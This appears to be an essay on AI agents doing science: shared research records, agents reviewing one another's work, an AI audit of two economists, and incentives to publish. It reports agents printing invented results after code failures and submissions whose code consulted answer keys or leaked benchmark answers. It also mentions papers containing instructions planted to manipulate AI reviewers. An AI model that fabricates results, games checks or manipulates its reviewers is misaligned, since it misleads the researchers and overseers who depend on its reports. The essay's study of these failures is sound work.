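Working on MATH-500 is very different from open research, because the laboratories were given their question and a program could score every idea. A plain list of what had been tried and how it scored might therefore have served them almost as well as a literature. They also chose their best techniques on the same 500 problems they reported, which inflates the final figure. The winning technique, which has the model reason in several ways and combines the answers, also improved results on other tests. For example, it raised GPT-4o mini's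 score on a set of medical exam questions from 74.9% to 81.6%. But Schmidgall and Moor found that the better discoveries were mostly variations on existing methods.

Some of the agents' reports also contained invented results. When an agent's code failed, the repair mechanism sometimes deleted the method under test and printed plausible numbers instead. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any score. A later agent that trusted one of the invented results would have been building on numbers that didn't come from an experiment.

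Agents do worse when nobody gives them a score to improve. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a six-day study in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had the same starting point as two human teams working on open problems. The agent did a good deal of engineering, but neither of its two papers made real progress, and experts rejected both. Stronger models have come out since. The agent also worked alone, so the study doesn't show what a shared literature would have added. The results do suggest that benchmark gains are a poor guide to progress on open questions.

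### A long chain with most of the gain at the start

Computer code can leave a more exact record of what built on what than citations do. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA had 13 agent workers store every contribution in Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Each entry recorded the earlier one it started from. Nobody assigned tasks, and in nearly twelve days the workers published 1,703 contributions, including failures and untested hypotheses.

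The agents had to give a new language model good starting weights without training it, by drawing on 141 existing models, none of which had the same dimensions. The score measured how badly the new model then predicted text, so lower was better. Random weights scored 3.39.

The workers clearly used one another's results. The best solution descended from 145 entries by 15 accounts, and 115 of the 144 links in its ancestry were between entries by different accounts. It is less clear how much this helped them. The first attempt, which copied weights from existing models, scored 4.68, worse than random. The account that posted it explained the failure, then tried a different approach based on the existing models' predictions of which words follow which. Within an hour and a half of its first post, that account alone had lowered the score to 2.13, achieving about 85% of the whole group's eventual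 improvement.

After 18 scored attempts, the figure was 1.93, and 98% of the improvement had been made. The next 1,106 scored attempts lowered it to 1.90. The last recorded gain was far smaller than the difference in results when the same code ran on two types of chip.

Cornish engineers also made small adjustments to a shared design, but theirs more than doubled the duty of the best engines. The agents may have had less room for improvement. Several of them concluded that small changes could no longer improve their approach, though nobody tested that explanation. Zhang and colleagues' run shows that a long series of results, each building on earlier ones, can produce very little progress. They did not run a second group without the shared record, which they say would be necessary to measure the record's effect on discovery.

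### Twelve weeks with 936 agents

Schmidgall later helped lead a much larger study, *A Society of AI Scientists*. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports that it has 43 authors and came out on 19 November 2026. The lead organisation, alphaXiv, is a company that runs a website for discussing research papers. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes the design and results in detail.

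The community grew in stages, from one laboratory to five and then to 35. The people who ran the laboratories provided hardware, a budget and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models. The agents shared a preprint server and a chat workspace, where they opened 229 rooms and exchanged around 9,500 messages.

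Blizovsky (2026) reports in the Hebrew article *936 AI Agents Ran Their Own Scientific Community for Three Months* that the agents produced 936 studies over twelve weeks, on subjects including machine learning, solar physics and checks of medical research. Most of the experiments trained or examined openly available language models of modest size, so that other agents could check a result by running the code. Every study came with its code and data, and a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them. The agents also reviewed one another's work and founded a journal in the final week.

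The agents had better conditions for passing on results than most human scientists have. Any agent could read and rerun everything. Agents also shared their failures. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, and once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited them just as often.

Yet the chains of citation, in which one study cites a second that cites a third, were no longer than a random baseline would predict. Even random citation can produce fairly long chains. If each of 936 studies cited one earlier study at random, the average study would be about six links from the start. Sustained lines of work, in which each study builds on the last one's result, should produce longer chains than chance would, but the agents' citations showed no sign of such lines.

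Twelve weeks is a short time, and many of the laboratories joined after the start. A human field would produce little in that time because its members work slowly, but these agents could finish and post a study within days. Agents may also have reused code or picked up ideas in the chat rooms without citing anybody. The finding is still the best evidence so far that a population can have a complete, open and well-documented literature without its research becoming cumulative.

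A second finding may help explain the first. The agents' largest line of research was continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad, Schmidgall and their co-authors compared the 125 main agent studies on it with 166 human papers that leading conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026. They found that 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a previously unknown effect, compared with only 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing one appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies.

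In most of the agent studies, the agent diagnosed a problem in a test environment it had built for itself and went no further. Where agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that the rest of the field could use. Later researchers can build on a method much more easily than on a diagnosis that holds in one agent's private test environment.

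The comparison favors the human papers, though, because conferences select for novelty and for fixes that work, and the agent studies had passed no such filter. The agents also belonged to a community that rewarded failures as much as successes. When the researchers compared 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months, which nobody had selected in this way, the gap in novelty was only 0.39 points on a ten-point scale. Two AI models scored the papers from the text alone, a method the same study found unreliable, so this smaller gap is uncertain too. The Times Higher Education headline *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) is fair, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which human papers are used for comparison.

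### Records that keep the failures

The failed attempts that human papers leave out can be expensive. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. An agent that sees only the final solution may spend money repeating the same failed attempts.

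In place of the paper they propose the agent-native research artifact, a folder of files in four layers:

- the reasoning, which lists each claim with the experiments that support it;
- the code, with every setting and the reason for it;
- a map of the whole investigation, including each abandoned attempt, how it failed and what the researchers learned;
- the evidence, meaning the raw output behind every number.

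Agents that read such records answered 93.7% of 450 questions about research projects correctly, against 72.4% for agents that read a conventional paper and its code. On questions about failed attempts, the scores were 81.4% and 15.7%. The records also raised agents' success rate at reproducing published experiments from 57.4% to 64.4%. Much of the advantage comes from extra information in the records, which Liu and colleagues compiled partly from experts' lists of missing details and from logs of earlier runs. The agents that read the papers never saw these sources. The tests therefore show that the missing information matters, but not how much the new format adds.

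Another experiment comes closer to testing accumulation. On five RE-Bench tasks, two agents tried to improve on an official solution, with eight hours and up to $50 each. One had the code and a paper-style description, while the other had the full record, including earlier agents' failures. Liu and colleagues removed any earlier attempt that had beaten the official solution, so neither agent could copy a winning answer.

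With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the agent with the record made a useful start sooner on all five tasks. On one task, which involved Rust programs, it settled on a productive idea after nine minutes. The other agent spent six hours rewording its prompts and came across the same idea after 395 minutes. The agent with the record finished ahead on three of the five tasks.

The agent with the record lost the other two tasks. In one, which was to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, it stuck to a design recommended in the record. Its rival, which had no list of recommendations, kept redesigning the program and after 48 minutes came up with the idea of compressing the input, which was not in the record. In the other task, the agent with the record worked through the alternative designs listed there, while its rival spent the full eight hours improving a single design and won.

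When Liu and colleagues repeated these two tasks with the older and weaker Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the record won both. They suggest that a record helps most when it contains ideas the agent could not have found alone. Five tasks is a small sample, and luck may decide which agent finds a good idea. But the pattern resembles Mokyr's worry that a society which preserves its knowledge well may turn it into orthodoxy. Liu and colleagues propose hiding parts of a record from capable agents, or labelling each entry with the model that produced it so that a stronger successor can judge which recorded failures to doubt.

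Weaker models also gain the most when the task is only to understand a paper. In *Knows*, Yu and Wang (2026) attached a structured summary of claims and evidence to each of 20 papers. Very small models answered 19% to 25% of questions correctly from the paper and 47% to 67% from the summary. More capable models benefited mainly from having less to read. The test did not require the models to do anything new with what they read.

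Keeping a record and using it well seem to be separate abilities. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes tests in which five agents carried their code and notes from one task to related ones. On average, they found better solutions sooner. With two stricter controls, however, only one agent, based on Sonnet 4.6, kept a substantial advantage. Agents that use past work badly will gain little from even a perfect archive.

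### Tacit knowledge in people and agents

Copying a model passes on even the skills that nobody could put into words, but agents are much worse at passing on experience. An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever it learns exists only in the text in front of it and the files it has saved. When the session ends, its successor gets only the files. An agent may need a note to remember that an experiment failed that morning, while a human researcher can remember last month's failure without one. On another of the RE-Bench tasks, repairing a damaged language model, the agent without the record tried a method after 19 minutes and gave it up when it visibly failed. After 350 minutes it tried the same method again, having forgotten the first attempt.

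The workers in Zhang and colleagues' run depended on the record in the same way. Whenever a session ended, a new one took over. On the eight accounts with surviving logs, three different models took turns, so an account that looked like one persistent researcher was a series of separate sessions reading the same history.

The system was designed to keep everything, but it still lost a good deal. Zhang and colleagues could not recover which models and prompts five of the workers had used, or which versions of the software and the existing models. Attempts to reproduce a result left no trace unless the worker posted them. Some knowledge also travelled outside the record. Eight workers shared a machine and could see which programs the others were running, and several chose their next experiment that way, including the one that wrote the winning version. Apprentices learn in much the same way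 when they watch the person at the next bench. A historian with only the written record would usually miss this kind of learning, but here the workers happened to mention it.

Designers have tried to save more of what agents learn. In Du and Chung's Station, an agent that takes over from Noesis II becomes Noesis III and can read the private notes of both its predecessors. A departing agent can also write its successor's job description. Liu and colleagues built a program that reviews each session when it ends and records the decisions, dead ends and open questions. The program also marks whether each idea came from a person or from the AI, and the agent in the next session can look up whatever is relevant to its task.

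Notes of this kind work well for the many details that researchers could have written down but didn't. Liu and colleagues examined 8,921 details that experts said were needed to reproduce 23 machine learning papers, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. Missing settings made up about a quarter of the gaps. Liu and colleagues call the missing information tacit knowledge, but an omitted setting is easy to write down. Agents' work already consists largely of text, so they can save such details with almost no extra effort.

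Know-how that is difficult to write down is harder to pass on. It includes knowing which anomaly is worth a week's work and, in a laboratory, how a cell culture looks just before it goes wrong. A model may have picked up some judgment about anomalies from its training, but no experiment here measured whether agents can pass on better judgment than they started with. None of these studies tested laboratory know-how, because their agents worked on computers. Liu and colleagues exclude laboratory biology and the making of new materials from their format until somebody has recorded the physical work digitally.

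Replacing the model causes a different loss, because the new model gets its predecessor's notes without the habits that made them understandable. The new model is usually more capable, but advice written for a weaker one may hold it back, as it did on two of the RE-Bench tasks. Station avoids the problem by allowing an agent to inherit only from the same model, so notes can't be passed on once the model that wrote them is withdrawn. The alternative is to train the next model on the records, which Liu and colleagues see as one of their uses. Experience would then become part of the model's skill, and every copy would have it. A laboratory that rents a closed model from a company can't do this itself and has to rely on notes.

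## Whether agents can check one another's work

A laboratory that trains its next model on agents' records also trains it on any mistakes in those records. Some of the reports in Schmidgall and Moor's experiment included invented results, which they caught by checking code and output by hand. Nobody can check the work of thousands of agents this way, so agents would have to do most of the checking themselves.

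How well agents can check one another's work depends on the kind of work. A proof assistant can check a proof line by line, and anyone with the code and data can rerun a calculation. But deciding what the result means takes judgment, which no program can certify. The first experimental scientists faced the same difficulty.

### From witnesses to referees

In the early 1660s very few people could repeat Robert Boyle's experiments with the air pump, an expensive machine that leaked and often broke down. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer describe how Boyle persuaded others. He had trials performed in front of fellows of the Royal Society, and witnesses could sign a register to confirm what they had seen. For people who were not there, he wrote long reports with detailed engravings and included the trials that failed. Shapin and Schaffer call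 this use of reports virtual witnessing, because a reader could picture the experiment almost as if he had been there.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes complained that the Royal Society chose who could be in the room, and he argued that air got into the pump, so the trials showed nothing about a vacuum. Witnesses could agree that a flame had gone out inside the glass, but they couldn't tell why just by watching.

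In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton listed "organized skepticism" among the norms of science. Scientists are supposed to withhold judgment until they have the evidence and to examine every claim by the same standards, whoever makes it. The norm doesn't require them to be modest about their own work, since their rivals have good reason to look for mistakes.

Refereeing took much longer to become normal. When the Royal Society took over the *Transactions* in 1752, it announced that its committee chose papers "without pretending to answer for the certainty of the facts", which remained the authors' responsibility. Fyfe and colleagues trace how the Society came to rely on referees in the nineteenth century, but many other journals left decisions to an editor well into the twentieth. In 1936 the *Physical Review* sent a paper by Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen to a referee. Einstein withdrew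 it in annoyance, although the referee had found a real mistake. *Nature* did not require outside refereeing until 1973. The historian Melinda Baldwin argues that peer review gained its present standing in the United States during the 1970s, when politicians were attacking how scientists spent public money and scientists needed to show that somebody was checking.

Referees also miss most errors, so agents don't have to be very good to match them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a trial in which 203 reviewers caught about a third of ten major errors, and 68% overlooked that the conclusions did not follow from the results. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, and short training packages helped only a little. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified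 an inserted flaw.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

In Lean, a theorem is a statement in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks its proof against fixed rules of logic, whoever wrote it. An agent can produce a million lines of clumsy argument, and the kernel will accept them only if every step follows. An author can still cheat by leaving a gap or adding an axiom, but Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so such cheating is easy to find.

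The guarantee applies only to the statement as typed, so someone must still check that it matches what the author meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if an agent forgets to require that a, b and c be positive, the formal statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Refuting that statement would reveal the omission but would not disprove Fermat's theorem.

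A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the assumptions contradict one another, anything follows from them, and the kernel will accept a short proof of a theorem that applies to nothing. Some of Lean's conventions also surprise newcomers. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers.

Reading a statement takes far less work than reading its proof. For Alpöge's Riemann proof, people needed to read only the final statement and the Mathlib definitions behind it, which many mathematicians had already used. An agent that invents a new concept must also define it, and a mistake in that definition could go unnoticed for much longer. A second agent could compare the definition with the intended meaning, but Lean cannot check that judgment.

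Lean doesn't show that a theorem is new either, but agents can help check this. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a test of a tool that retrieves earlier work. The tool found every exact copy of a planted earlier claim, nearly all the paraphrases and about three quarters of the results spread across several papers, with no false alarms.

### Checks that run the code

Outside mathematics, the closest equivalent to checking a proof in Lean is repeating the calculation. Roots of Progress' *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* describes how Claude reproduced all twelve coefficients in the main tables of a study of voting by mail, then extended the study to later elections. A doctoral student who redid the extension by hand found some mistakes, but the student's data and Claude's had a correlation above 0.99.

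Agents used to be worse than people at checking research. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams to reproduce published social science. Some teams worked without AI, others had ChatGPT as an assistant, and the rest left ChatGPT to do most of the work. The teams without AI found significantly more major errors than either of the other groups, though the models used are now long out of date.

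The best recent evidence comes from the Journal of Agent Research, founded by one laboratory in the community of 936 agents. Maier reports that it handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Its referees, who read only a paper's text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors had disclosed the limitation.

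Such an objection is almost no evidence of whether a paper is sound. If half of a large pile of drafts are broken and an editor sets aside every draft that draws the objection, only about 52% of the drafts set aside will be broken.

Reading the code worked much better. When a credit outage stopped the referees, the journal's agent editor read the programs behind three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes had found a mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each. One program described as verifying answers was looking them up in the answer key. Another submission's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a script in the third replaced failed attempts with the right answer. Less than two minutes after the editor warned about these problems, another agent rechecked its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew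 it. Without the leaked answers, the reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A guest editor then wrote scripts to test 276 of the referees' criticisms against the data that authors had deposited. Of the 156 criticisms rated major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, and so did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees' judgment of what was serious therefore had some value. But rejecting papers because of the major criticisms alone would have been wrong about half the time, and ignoring the minor ones would have missed 24 serious problems. A sensible journal could use reviews to decide which tests to run and base its decisions on the results.

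Agents can check work by rerunning it only when a computer can repeat the research. A rerun can confirm that the code produces the reported number, but it won't reveal that a survey question was confusing or that someone mislabelled a cell culture before the data reached the computer.

The agents were also weakest at interpretation, where running the code helps least. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed, although a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. Agents once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when a program sends too many requests, and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

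### Checks that only read the paper

Experimenters can measure how well a reviewer finds errors by planting some in real papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used 357 errors in 30 preprints from astrophysics and machine learning, and found that the share detected differed by about 50 percentage points among three leading models given the same prompt. An editor who relies on an AI referee therefore needs to know which model it is.

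A reviewer has to recognise sound work as well as catch errors, because one that objects to everything will catch every error. Torres summarises a preprint in which four models reviewed 200 papers already published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews, with rates for individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. When the experimenters planted one flaw in each paper, the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Some of the harsh reviews may have been right, since published papers can have flaws, but the models disagreed too much about the same papers for all of them to be right.

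A reviewer may also notice an error but give it little weight. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in a paper's prose so that they contradicted the rest of it. More than nine in ten reviews from each AI reviewer quoted at least one wrong number, yet the errors lowered the paper's score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Deleting all the experiments and tables lowered the score by about 6 points with Claude Opus, about 2.5 with the smaller Sonnet and not at all with Haiku, the smallest. An agent that revises its paper to raise such a score has very little reason to get the numbers right.

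### Why ten reviewers can be worth little more than one

With reviews at four cents each, an obvious remedy is to commission more of them. This works only if the reviewers make different mistakes.

If a reviewer catches 70 of 100 errors, ten such reviewers that miss errors independently of one another will almost certainly catch all 100, because the chance that all ten miss any given error is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if the ten are copies of one model, and 25 of the errors are of a kind that model never detects, each copy catches 70 of the other 75 and misses a random five. A second copy will find nearly all of the five that the first missed, leaving almost nothing for the other eight to find. Together, the ten copies catch 75 errors, only five more than one copy does.

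The same thing happens when reviewers give scores. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of ρ with one another, then the average of *n* reviewers is only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten reviewers and a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2. An editor with ten matching reviews would probably feel far more confident than that justifies.

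According to Maier, the agents in the 936-agent community shared blind spots because many of them ran on the same families of models. Litvak's results suggest that mixing models helps. All the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake, so even models from different companies seem to have trouble noticing missing information.

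However, Litvak did not count false alarms, which also accumulate when reviews are pooled. If each of ten independent reviewers wrongly objects to 20% of sound papers, 89% of sound papers will receive at least one wrong objection, and someone will have to decide which objections to believe.

Copies of the same model can reach different results. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and the same six hypotheses. The results varied substantially, largely because the agents measured the same thing in different ways, as human researchers do. Running many copies can therefore show how much a result depends on the choice of measure, though it can't reveal a measure that none of the copies would try.

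Human reviewers may be losing some of their independence as they start to use the same models. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measured how much reviewers' criticisms of the same paper overlapped at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. It was higher between two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written than between two unflagged reviews. However, the detector also flags 39.5% of human reviews that a language model has only polished, so a flag doesn't show whether the reviewer or the model came up with the criticisms.

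### A conference with AI reviewers

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, was the first conference where AI agents were both the main authors and the reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 253 complete submissions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored every paper from 1 to 6, using the same instructions. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48.

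Some models scored papers much higher than others. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23. On the 79 papers that people also scored, GPT-5 differed from the human expert by an average of 0.91 points, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73. Gemini described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". That paper's human reviewer suspected that its authors had either not finished their experiments or shown only the favourable results.

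The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48. That number can't be used in the formula for correlated errors, because good reviewers should agree somewhat when some papers are better than others. The models' agreement with people is also hard to interpret, because Bianchi and colleagues had adjusted the instructions until the AI scores tracked human ones on papers from an earlier conference. No human expert reviewed the 174 papers that the models had screened out, so nobody knows how many of them were good.

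The AI reviewers found real mistakes. One found a statistic given as 0.0148 in a paper's text and 0.005 in a table, and all three flagged an abstract that contradicted the results. A separate program searched for every reference online, and only about 44% of submissions had no suspicious ones. Another check found two papers containing instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, which would not work on a human referee.

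People still had to judge whether the work mattered. *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (Science News, 2025) quotes the astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, who reviewed some of the papers and found them technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". She worried that technical skill could hide poor scientific judgment. Newer models may do better than the three that reviewed the papers, which are all more than a year old, but a paper's importance is much harder to test than its arithmetic.

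### The audit of Saez and Zucman

In October 2026 an anonymous author used agents to check the work of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, two prominent Berkeley economists who study inequality and the taxation of the rich. *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* covers 138 papers that one or both wrote, often with others. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper without seeing the other's work. They recalculated the main numbers from the economists' own files where they could, and checked whether cited sources supported the claims. A third agent then tried to refute each problem they reported, discarded the ones it refuted and graded the rest.

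That left 2,035 problems, 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number. Among major and moderate errors with a clear direction, 97% made the paper's claim look stronger than it should have. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) publicised the audit in a blog post with the same title and called for "a radical revaluation" of the research and the policy arguments associated with it.

Zucman called the audit a hit job. He replied that researchers around the world had scrutinised the audited work for years and that its code and data were public (Kelkar, 2026, *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*). The audit's author had shared neither code nor data for the audit. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. welcomes cheap replication by AI and expects it to transform research. But he thinks that replications must themselves be replicable, and that the audit's failure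 to meet that standard is enough to justify ignoring it. EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) noted that the audit's website cited no independent review of its findings.

Pielke's verdict seems too strict for individual findings, since readers can check many of them without the auditor's code. According to the audit, one paper's monthly wealth series puts the stock market crash of March 2020 in January. In another example, Zucman and Ben Tippet expect a proposed British tax on fortunes above £100 million to raise £10.41 billion. They assumed that everyone liable already pays income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth, but a study they cite uses 1.2% for those worth less than a billion. With the study's figures, the audit's revenue estimate is £8.01 billion. Anyone can look up the two rates and repeat the calculation.

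Other findings are disagreements over method. One of the audit's objections is that a paper counts all corporate tax as paid by shareholders, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. Saez and Zucman have argued openly for their rule. An agent that lists this choice alongside an error like a misdated crash resembles the text-only referees who kept objecting to limitations the authors had disclosed.

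The totals are less reliable than the individual findings. The third agent graded problems by how far they undermined a paper's main claim, so it probably gave a low grade, or none, to errors whose correction would strengthen the claim. This could account for much of the 97% even if the economists had made honest mistakes both for and against their claims. *Replication reflections* warns of "negative fishing", which means trying many unplanned re-analyses until one makes a result disappear. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents show how many different answers can come from the same data.

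The audit also has no comparison group. In *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026), Cowen quotes a test in which The Economist and the checking company Refine examined 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted that year. AI models and a human reviewer flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, and one paper in ten had at least one grave error. The audit found about 15 problems per paper. Because the two used different methods, the lower figure doesn't show that Saez and Zucman are more careful than their colleagues, but the comparison does show that a large total means little by itself. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (2026), the philosopher Lee warns that scientists have often taken a marker of credibility out of context and used it for something it doesn't measure. A count of problems is easy to misuse in this way.

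*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) offers a better model for such audits. Its open-source program ran on 4,452 sets of code and data from five economics journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. The program applies the same checks to every author's work, and anyone who doubts a discrepancy can rerun it. Economists still have to work out which discrepancies matter.

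## Who publishes and who gets credit when agents make discoveries

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro could check thousands of economics articles only because the economists who wrote them had published their code and data. Researchers had to acquire the habit of publishing. For most of European history, anyone who learned something valuable about nature had good reasons to hide it, and the companies that own research agents have some of the same reasons today.

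### Claiming a discovery without revealing it

The economic historian Paul David (2001) describes how strong the case for secrecy once looked in *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’*. Medieval scholars thought ordinary people should not have knowledge that gave power over material things. Merchants hid new trade routes, and craftsmen hid their recipes. Alchemists went on working in secret into the eighteenth century, alongside the new scientific societies. Early patents did little to encourage new inventions. Rulers mostly granted them to attract foreign craftsmen, who brought techniques already known elsewhere and wanted protection from the apprentices they would have to train.

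Discoverers who kept their findings secret risked someone else finding the same thing and getting the credit. Some seventeenth-century scientists dealt with this by publishing anagrams. In 1676 Robert Hooke printed the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he rearranged them as *ut tensio, sic vis*, Latin for "as the extension, so the force". This was his law that a spring stretches in proportion to the force pulling it. The fourteen letters have about 1.2 billion possible orders, so readers were unlikely to find the right one, but Hooke could later argue that he had known the law in 1676.

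Anagrams were imperfect evidence because the same letters can often make more than one sentence. In 1610 Galileo sent out an anagram of a sentence saying that he had seen Saturn as three bodies, which turned out to be the planet and its rings. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a clumsy Latin sentence about two moons of Mars.

A company could now do the same thing more reliably with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the code or, in practice, find another file with the same code. If a company posted the hash of a Lean proof today, it could release the proof years later and show that the proof existed when the company posted the hash. Until then, other researchers would learn nothing from the hash, just as readers of Hooke's anagram could not test his law or build on it.

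### Why patrons preferred open science

David asks why a community that published its discoveries grew out of such a secretive world. His answer begins with the princes and nobles who supported scholars at their courts. By the late sixteenth century, mathematics had become important in many practical matters, but few patrons could tell a good mathematician from a bad one. Economists call this problem asymmetric information, because the person doing the work knows far more about its quality than the person paying for it.

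A scholar who worked in secret could offer a patron little except his own word. If he published, other experts would test his claims, and the patron could rely on the scholar's reputation among them. A public reputation could also win the scholar a place at another court. Because Europe was politically divided, several patrons often competed for the same scholars, who could then ask for more money and more freedom in their work.

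On this account, patrons did not need to care whether publication helped research as a whole. David also points out that a university scientist who publishes and a company scientist who doesn't may use the same methods today. The experimental method alone therefore can't explain open science.

The reward for publishing was priority, the recognition for finding something first. Merton, the sociologist who described organized skepticism, argued in 1957 that scientists fight over priority because the scientific community values originality above almost everything else. He also described a norm that findings belong to the whole community. The discoverer keeps only the recognition, and has to publish the finding to get it.

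A race for priority encourages people to publish quickly, but also to hide unfinished work and release results before they are ready. The race also depends on outside support. David (2014), in *The Republic of Open Science*, argues that open science is less secure than commercial research, which pays for itself, and that changes in government funding and regulation can easily damage open science.

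### Research that only contributors can use

The biochemist Terence Kealey and the economist Martin Ricketts are more optimistic about voluntary sharing. Economists usually treat scientific knowledge as a public good, meaning that nobody can stop others from using it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. If so, researchers would rather copy than contribute, and governments have to pay for research. Kealey and Ricketts object that copying is hard because much knowledge is tacit, so people can use what others publish only if they do research themselves. They call such knowledge a contribution good.

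In Kealey and Ricketts's model, each researcher pays a cost *c* to take part and receives a benefit *H*(*n*), which grows with the number of active researchers, *n*. Suppose that taking part costs 30 a year and that each other participant's results are worth 3. A researcher with five colleagues receives 15 and loses money, one with ten breaks even, and one with eleven makes a profit of 3. Hardly anyone wants to start below this threshold, but once the group passes it, each newcomer makes taking part more attractive to everyone else, so the group keeps growing. Kealey and Ricketts think Britain crossed such a threshold in the Industrial Revolution, with the help of societies and clubs that brought enough people together.

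Sharing is so beneficial in the model partly because people can combine ideas. If ten people each share one idea, each of them can choose from 1,023 combinations of one or more ideas after producing only one.

Kealey and Ricketts's best evidence on copying is a 1981 study of 48 products in New England, in which Edwin Mansfield and colleagues found that imitation cost on average 65% as much as innovation. But saving a third of the cost still gives a company some reason to wait for others to innovate first. Kealey and Ricketts reply that the figure leaves out the research staff a company must keep to understand other people's discoveries at all.

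Agents could weaken the reason for sharing in the model. They can make some use of a new paper in almost any field at very little cost, so a company could use everyone else's results and publish none of its own. With ten thousand agents, it might even cross the threshold without outside contributors.

That second possibility is easy to exaggerate. Copies of one model are likely to add less to one another's knowledge than ten thousand different people would, and even human scientists did worse when the First World War cut them off from scientists on the other side. But even a company that still gained a good deal from reading its competitors' results would have much less need to let them read its own.

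### When a company would publish

An agent has no career to advance, so the incentive to publish has to apply to whoever owns the agent or pays for its research. Academics such as Gusev and Bernal Neira have the usual reasons to release what their agents produce. A company also has to consider what its rivals would do with the result.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each make one discovery. A company that keeps its discovery secret earns 10 million dollars from it. If the company publishes, it earns only 6 million, because its rival can also use the discovery. The rival then earns 5 million from it. The table shows each company's total earnings in millions of dollars.

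| | B keeps its discovery secret | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its discovery secret | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 15, B earns 6 |
| A publishes | A earns 6, B earns 15 | A earns 11, B earns 11 |

A earns 4 million more by keeping its discovery secret, whether or not B publishes. B faces the same choice, so both companies keep their discoveries secret and earn 10 million each, although they would earn 11 million each if both published.

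Credit can lead both companies to publish. If it brings each one new customers, recruits and investors worth $5 million, that outweighs the $4 million each gives up by publishing. But neither company counts the discovery's value to everyone else. If the credit were worth only $3 million to a company, it might keep secret a method that would save other laboratories $1 billion.

Companies may also share discoveries if they expect to keep making them. Suppose each company publishes every year until the other stops. A company that withholds a discovery gains 4 million once, then loses 1 million in every later year because the exchange has ended. By the fifth of those years, it has lost more than it gained. Cornish engineers kept up an exchange for decades, but their mines reported monthly figures that everyone could compare. An AI company can't easily tell whether its rival is withholding a discovery.

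Keeping a discovery secret also helps little if a rival is about to make the same one. The owner will soon lose its lead anyway, and whoever announces first will get the credit.

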